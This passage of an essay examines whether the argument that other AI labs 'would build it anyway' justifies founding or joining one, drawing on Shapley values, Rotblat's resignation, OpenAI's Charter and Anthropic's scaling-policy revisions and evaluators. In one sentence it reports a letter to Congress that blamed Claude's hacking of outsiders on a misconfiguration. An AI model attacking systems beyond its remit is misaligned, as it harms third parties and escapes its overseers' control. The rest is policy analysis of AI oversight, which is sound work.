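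Sempere thinks people should also use Shapley values to make decisions. In one of his examples, twenty people can each join a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or work alone on something worth 10. If they go by counterfactual contributions, each compares 100 with 10 and joins, for a total of 100. If they go by Shapley values, each compares 5 with 10 and works alone, for a total of 200.

The example is a good argument for planning together. But if nineteen people have joined and won't reconsider, the twentieth would gain 10 by leaving and lose the whole 100. Founders deciding alone should therefore compare the world with and without their lab. If the heads of all the labs could decide together, they should compare the results of different joint plans, and it would no longer matter that each lab is replaceable.

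### The employee's decision

Far more people decide whether to work at a lab than whether to found one, and prospective employees are in a position much closer to George's. An engineer who turns down a job at Anthropic doesn't reduce the number of competing labs, because the company will hire someone else. Sempere considers a post worth 100 units with three qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. Each applicant's counterfactual contribution is 0, because another applicant could fill the post. Under Shapley values, which divide the credit among everyone involved, the organisation that created the post gets 75 units and each applicant gets about 8.

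Real applicants are rarely so interchangeable. The careers charity 80,000 Hours used to emphasise replaceability, but qualified its advice in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It warned that nobody should feel confident that replaceability makes a job unimportant without a much more detailed analysis. It suggested that applicants ask the employer what would happen if it couldn't hire them, and pointed out that people especially well suited to a job are probably not very replaceable. A researcher whom every frontier company wants to hire can't assume that someone equally good would otherwise take the job.

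In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith separates Anthropic's effect on the world from the effect of his own job, working on Claude's constitution. He thinks he could be right to work there even if the company did more harm than good. He expects that employees, by default, strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm, though the good done in a particular job can outweigh this. He knows people working on safety at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

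Someone might also think Anthropic is a good thing and still conclude that they would do more good in government, or that a job speeding up its next model would do harm. In doubting his own move, Carlsmith mostly wondered whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere. He also gives weight to the argument that his job, writing better instructions for AI systems, may achieve little because the greatest danger comes from systems that disobey their instructions.

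Some effects of joining a company depend on who joins. Carlsmith worries that his move will lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should, and he wrote the essay partly to show how limited his endorsement was. A little-known person in the same job would lend the company much less credibility.

The job may also change the person. MacAskill lists corruption by colleagues among the objections to his own proposal, and suggests declaring one's intentions so publicly that abandoning them would be embarrassing. Carlsmith partly does this in his essay, where he says that if he decides joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. He also plans to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave, or to see Anthropic's shares lose value. A reader commenting on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* asked why he would accept shares at all, when finding that Claude was unsafe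 to train further or release could cost him huge sums. The objection seems fair, because it concerns the judgement Anthropic was hiring him to exercise.

Employees as a group are not replaceable in the way that each of them is. One researcher's resignation would hardly slow Anthropic, but several hundred at once might cripple it. Each can honestly say that the company would carry on without her, although it exists only because so many people like her work there. Similarly, each of Parfit's torturers could say that his own contribution makes no perceptible difference to any victim, although together they cause severe pain.

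### Acts that are wrong whoever would otherwise do them

Some of Anthropic's critics reject these calculations. They think racing to build something with a serious chance of killing everyone is simply wrong, as murder is. They argue that if several people are planning to kill Bob, nobody else may join in on the grounds that their own attempt would be slightly less likely to succeed. Carlsmith doesn't go that far, but he thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it. He also says that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everybody.

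One reply is that AI's builders don't intend to kill anyone. MacAskill's distinction between intended and unintended harm puts a lab closer to the petrochemical company than to the hit man. But lack of intent is a weaker excuse when the possible side effect is everyone's death and nobody has asked people's permission.

Another reply is to ask what Bob would want. He might well prefer that a reluctant killer replace a determined one, but he would not want one more person trying to kill him. He would much rather the newcomer called the police, if there were any. This is a useful test for a lab because it distinguishes replacing a dangerous company from adding another, and compares both with raising the alarm.

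Consequentialists can also defend firm prohibitions. People miscalculate, especially in their own favour, so a rule such as "don't join the race" may have better results than letting each company decide whether it is an exception. Opponents answer that the rule works only if enough others follow it, and that a lone company that stays out may just leave the technology to people who never considered the rule.

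Glover himself worried about people generally believing that they could do wrong whenever it made no difference. According to the Pomona College notes, they would use specious versions of the argument to excuse terrible behaviour, so it might be better if few people knew of the argument. AI companies have made it in public, where any competitor can borrow it. Carlsmith's example of a bad version is somebody saying that others will build AI anyway "and I want to be part of the action".

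Refusing can also have side effects. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less", which makes it easier for others to refuse. Some critics expect that if a leading lab closed because it feared causing human extinction, the public and its rivals' employees would take the danger much more seriously. Others doubt that its competitors would change course. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms drew support from its rivals' employees, but it didn't stop the rivals from signing.

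## Commitments that would follow from the marginal case

A lab that builds advanced AI because less careful companies would build it anyway has less reason to do so if those companies slow down or become more careful. That reason can disappear even if the lab itself does not change.

In the earlier example of a fourth lab, the lab has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it is the first to build powerful AI, and it is as likely to be first as each of its three rivals. Suppose its entry also makes the rivals hurry, which adds one percentage point to their risk.

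| Rivals' risk without the lab | Total risk with the lab | Lab's effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.25% | −1.75 points |
| 16% | 15.25% | −0.75 points |
| 13% | 13% | none |
| 11% | 11.5% | +0.5 points |

The lab makes the world safer as long as its rivals' risk would be above 13% without it. If that risk were 11%, the lab would still be more careful than its rivals, but the harm from the hurry it causes would outweigh the benefit of its care. A lab that only checked whether it was safer than its rivals would not notice that it was now making the world less safe.

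A lab that took its marginal argument seriously would therefore write down what it thinks would happen without it, in enough detail for outsiders to check. It might predict that a competitor would match its best model within two months, or that other companies would drop a particular safety test if it left. It would also say what evidence would change its mind, such as rivals cutting their testing short whenever it released a model, and at what point it would slow down or leave. It would review all of this regularly, since a forecast made in 2021 is a poor guide to 2026.

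The lab's presence may make its rivals safer. If they would relax their precautions after it left, the lab should base its comparison on the risk they would pose then, which could be higher than their risk today. This is a legitimate reason to stay, but it also serves the lab's interests, so the lab ought to give evidence for it.

### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, did early research on the atomic bomb in England with James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. Both then joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. Rotblat joined because he feared that Germany would build one first.

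He later said, as quoted in the book *Joseph Rotblat*, that he could see from the beginning that this reason didn't really justify his being there. But he couldn't be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut, so he kept working, unhappily. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project, "in fact a long time before". He decided that his presence "was no longer justified", resigned and went back to England.

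Rotblat learned only long afterward that his reason no longer applied, because he couldn't find out what his rivals were doing. An AI lab has the same problem if it says it would slow down once its competitors were careful enough, since it can't see what they do internally.

After Rotblat's death, Holdren wrote in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Most of his colleagues stayed, some perhaps because the war with Japan was still going on and a bomb might end it. But anyone who had joined only because of Germany was in the same position as Rotblat. People can easily find a new reason to continue work that is already under way, especially if nobody wrote down the original reason.

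Leaving was also unpleasant. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) recounts that Chadwick was shown a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of spying, and that Rotblat's belongings disappeared on the train journey home. Rotblat was forbidden to tell his fellow scientists why he was going, so his departure could not prompt them to ask whether their own reasons still held. He had much more influence later, when he campaigned openly against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, the organisation he had founded.

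### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the final stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

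OpenAI's commitment to help another project is closer to what the marginal case implies than most corporate promises are. It depends on an event outside the company, with a rough probability and date attached, and specifies what OpenAI would then do. Helping the other project would also do more good than closing, because it would both remove a competitor from the race and give the safer team more staff and computers.

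The clause is also weak because OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to building AGI. A company that considers itself the careful one is unlikely to find a safer project to assist. The clause is easiest to apply if one rival pulls far ahead. When several companies overtake one another every couple of months, OpenAI can argue that the other project won't get there first.

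OpenAI has nevertheless used the clause as evidence of its good intentions. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises one commentator's argument that Anthropic fits the clause's description and that OpenAI should therefore stop competing with it.

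OpenAI may have abandoned the promise. The new principles it published in April 2026 omit it (Euronews, 2026), although the Charter was still on the company's website in June. A company can change its mind about such a promise, but OpenAI made this one for the benefit of people who might otherwise have opposed its building AGI, and they deserve an explanation of what changed.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

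In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI outgrew the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic would have had to pause even if every competitor had continued.

| Version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind the models |
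| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise, but allows six months of improvements instead of three between full assessments |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires defences against sophisticated insiders at the level then coming into force |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the promise to pause with plans for Anthropic, recommendations for the industry and promises that depend on competitors |

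Anthropic said in version 3 that the overall risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up "less safe". It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

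Anthropic had practical reasons too. It had left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, and now thought some of them might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and judged it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by setting easy requirements for the higher levels, but said this would go against the spirit of the policy.

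In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He is right that some people had relied on that commitment. But it never fit the argument that Anthropic makes the world safer by taking part in AI development. If that argument is correct, it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause while less careful companies continued, and its commitments should depend on what those companies do.

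An appendix to version 3 contains promises of that kind, mostly about "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The appendix doesn't cover the situation in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its significant lead has gone |
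| Every competitor at this level can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The last situation looks the most like 2026, because rivals are typically a couple of months apart. It is also the one in which labs most often say that others would build AI anyway. Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

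If Anthropic judges that the industry is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own systems are relatively safe, its published risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must both approve the report. Otherwise, it needs approval only from the chief executive and one other officer.

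This is better than saying "others will do it anyway" in an essay, because the company has to set out the argument every three to six months. But Anthropic defines the argument too narrowly, as the claim that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic's progress makes OpenAI hurry, some of the risk from OpenAI's systems is avoidable, and Anthropic is partly responsible for it. The list of required topics includes the good Anthropic can do through research and policy, but not how much Anthropic speeds up the race.

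### What Anthropic does alone and what it asks of others

In September 2026 Amodei separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those that needed other companies. Anthropic committed immediately to embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wanted limits on the pace of development to come from industry-wide agreement, and noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

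The division makes sense for a lab that relies on its marginal effect. Anthropic loses some time and secrecy by inviting inspectors, but this doesn't put a less careful company in the lead, as a long slowdown might. Inspectors can also help with Rotblat's problem. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence that they are careful. Evaluators inside Anthropic can report only on Anthropic, so evaluators inside those companies would be a good source of that evidence.

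By October a team from METR was working at Anthropic. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted the team's reports and whether any finding depended on the redacted evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess.

The first results show why someone other than the lab should judge whether the lab has met a condition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

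Anthropic voluntarily postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January (Faisal, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, 2026). It also adopted a 14-day wait before using its newest models to improve later ones (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, so the wait Anthropic has adopted on its own is roughly a fifth as long.

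Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. That effect is small, but larger than the one he expects from the training delay. These steps also complicate the argument that stopping alone is futile, because Anthropic evidently believes it can give up six weeks of training without leaving the future to someone worse. Outsiders would learn much more from a number, published in advance, for how much of its lead Anthropic would give up for safety than from a general statement that one company can't pause.

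### The promise to stop

Anthropic's most dramatic condition is in brackets in Amodei's November essay. After saying he believes it is possible to build AI safely, he adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the appendix on competitors, this promise doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

Stopping would fit the marginal case in one extreme case, where nobody could build advanced AI safely. A careful lab would then be no better than a careless one, so Anthropic would gain nothing by being ahead. By stopping, it would at least no longer add to the rush, and it might persuade others that the danger was real.

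But a lab should usually leave long before it reaches that conclusion. Safe AI might be possible after ten years of research when the race allows only two. Or Anthropic might be able to build AI safely while its presence makes everyone else more dangerous, as in the last row of the first table above. The bracketed sentence gives no test for either case and doesn't say who would decide. People who have spent years building a company and own a lot of its stock are unlikely to be the first to conclude that it can't build AI safely.

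Lifland disagrees with the passage and proposes a policy with clearer conditions. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. This is a plan for a country, and a company couldn't carry it out alone. But Lifland states what would start and end the pause, and both depend on what rivals do.

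### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, attacked Anthropic's record after someone leaked a draft federal AI safety law that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would have overridden parts of state law, and critics thought it made dangerous models too hard for the government to block. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company wanted a reasonable balance and would revise parts of the draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, suspected Anthropic of putting its business interests first.

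The bill mattered because a company that says it can't slow down alone has a particular duty to support strong laws. Calvin wrote on 19 October that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, and two days later Amodei answered him at length, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. The table groups Calvin's nine criticisms, as Mowshowitz lists them, by Amodei's reply.

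| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own chip team, $500 billion of computing deals, Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks, heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that came before his call for pacing |
| Version 3 of the scaling policy, and a weaker second framework with no binding rules on the use of models inside the company | Needed for flexibility |
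| A letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for Claude's hacking of outsiders, the comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft law | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Before he answered these points, Amodei listed nine of his own decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included its support for California's safety law and for export controls, its strict filters against biological weapons, its clash with the Pentagon and its gift of stock to a public benefit fund. He also said that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

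Sacrifices like these are evidence about motive. A company that gives up part of its lead for safety is more likely to keep an inconvenient promise later, which makes Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop somewhat easier to believe. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sacrificed a lot in these decisions, but he thinks other considerations forced several of them. If he is right, those decisions are weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do with a free choice.

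But how much Anthropic gives up doesn't measure its effect on the world, and several items compare Anthropic with a less cautious version of itself when they should compare it with a world without Anthropic. Holding back Mythos was safer than releasing it in February, but without Anthropic there would have been no Mythos in February to hold back, so the restraint mostly limited a danger the company had itself created. The benefit that counts in Anthropic's favour is the head start its partners had in fixing flaws, since by October Anthropic thought China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting them.

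The filters have the same problem. They prevent people from using Claude to make a weapon, but if Claude didn't exist, nobody could use it for that anyway. Laws and export controls are more likely to have a marginal effect because they also bind other companies. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger California law than the one that passed, and that others limited its strength. If so, they had a lot of influence on the result, and it is hard to say how much Anthropic changed it.

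Calvin's list doesn't measure marginal effect either. The $500 billion of computing deals sped up the race only to the extent that rivals would not have bought the same chips. Neither man chose his items at random, so comparing the lengths of their lists can't show Anthropic's overall effect.

A prediction from Anthropic would be more useful than a list. Before holding back its next model, Anthropic could say which rivals it expects to do the same, by when, and what it would conclude if none did. A prediction could also test Amodei's claim that the race to the top works much better when Anthropic is in the lead. He accepts that it works to some extent when Anthropic is behind, so he could say which safety practices he expects rivals to stop copying if the company falls to third place.

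### The case for flexibility

There are good reasons not to make such conditions binding. A careful lab may promise to leave if a test gives a certain result, then find that the test was a bad one. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. By October 2024 the company had decided that the levels of ability it originally had in mind didn't require them, so it changed the threshold to trigger further tests instead. A binding rule would have made it spend time and money on safeguards it no longer thought necessary.

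An exit is also hard to reverse. A lab that closed would lose its staff and computers to its competitors within months, so it couldn't easily start again if it had misjudged them. A careless rival that knew exactly what would make the lab close might have an incentive to bring it about. A lab that could close at any time may also find it hard to hire the safety researchers who are supposed to justify its existence.

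Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. People who thought the 2023 promise was unbreakable had misread it, though Anthropic could have done more to correct them.

A flexible promise is weakest when the company has the most to lose by keeping it. Anthropic's own experience gives some support to firm rules, since it says its old policy made it develop better safeguards, which had become a requirement for launching a model. It hopes that grading itself on "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals will have a similar effect. That may happen, but missing a goal would hurt the company much less than being unable to launch a model.

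A conditional promise avoids much of this. In the earlier example of a careful lab and its only rival, the lab rated the outcome 60 if both built, 70 if only it built, 50 if only the rival built and 100 if both stopped.

| Lab's policy | If the rival builds | If the rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Always build | 60 | 70 |
| Always stop | 50 | 100 |
| Stop if the rival stops | 60 | 100 |

Promising to stop if the rival stops is at least as good as always continuing or always stopping, whatever the rival does. It doesn't leave the rival to build alone. But the lab has to know what the rival is doing, so the promise is only as good as the inspections, and if both companies make it, each may wait for the other to stop first.

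In June 2026 Anthropic made a very demanding offer of this kind. It would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic also wanted rules on what would trigger or lift the pause and who would oversee it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI said that week that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

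Smaller offers would be easier to accept. Anthropic could say that it will lengthen its 14-day wait to 30 days once OpenAI and Google adopt a 14-day wait, and to 60 days once they adopt 30. Evaluators in each company would confirm the waits. If the others refused, Anthropic would lose only the two weeks it has already given up, and it would have better evidence for its claim that they would carry on without it.
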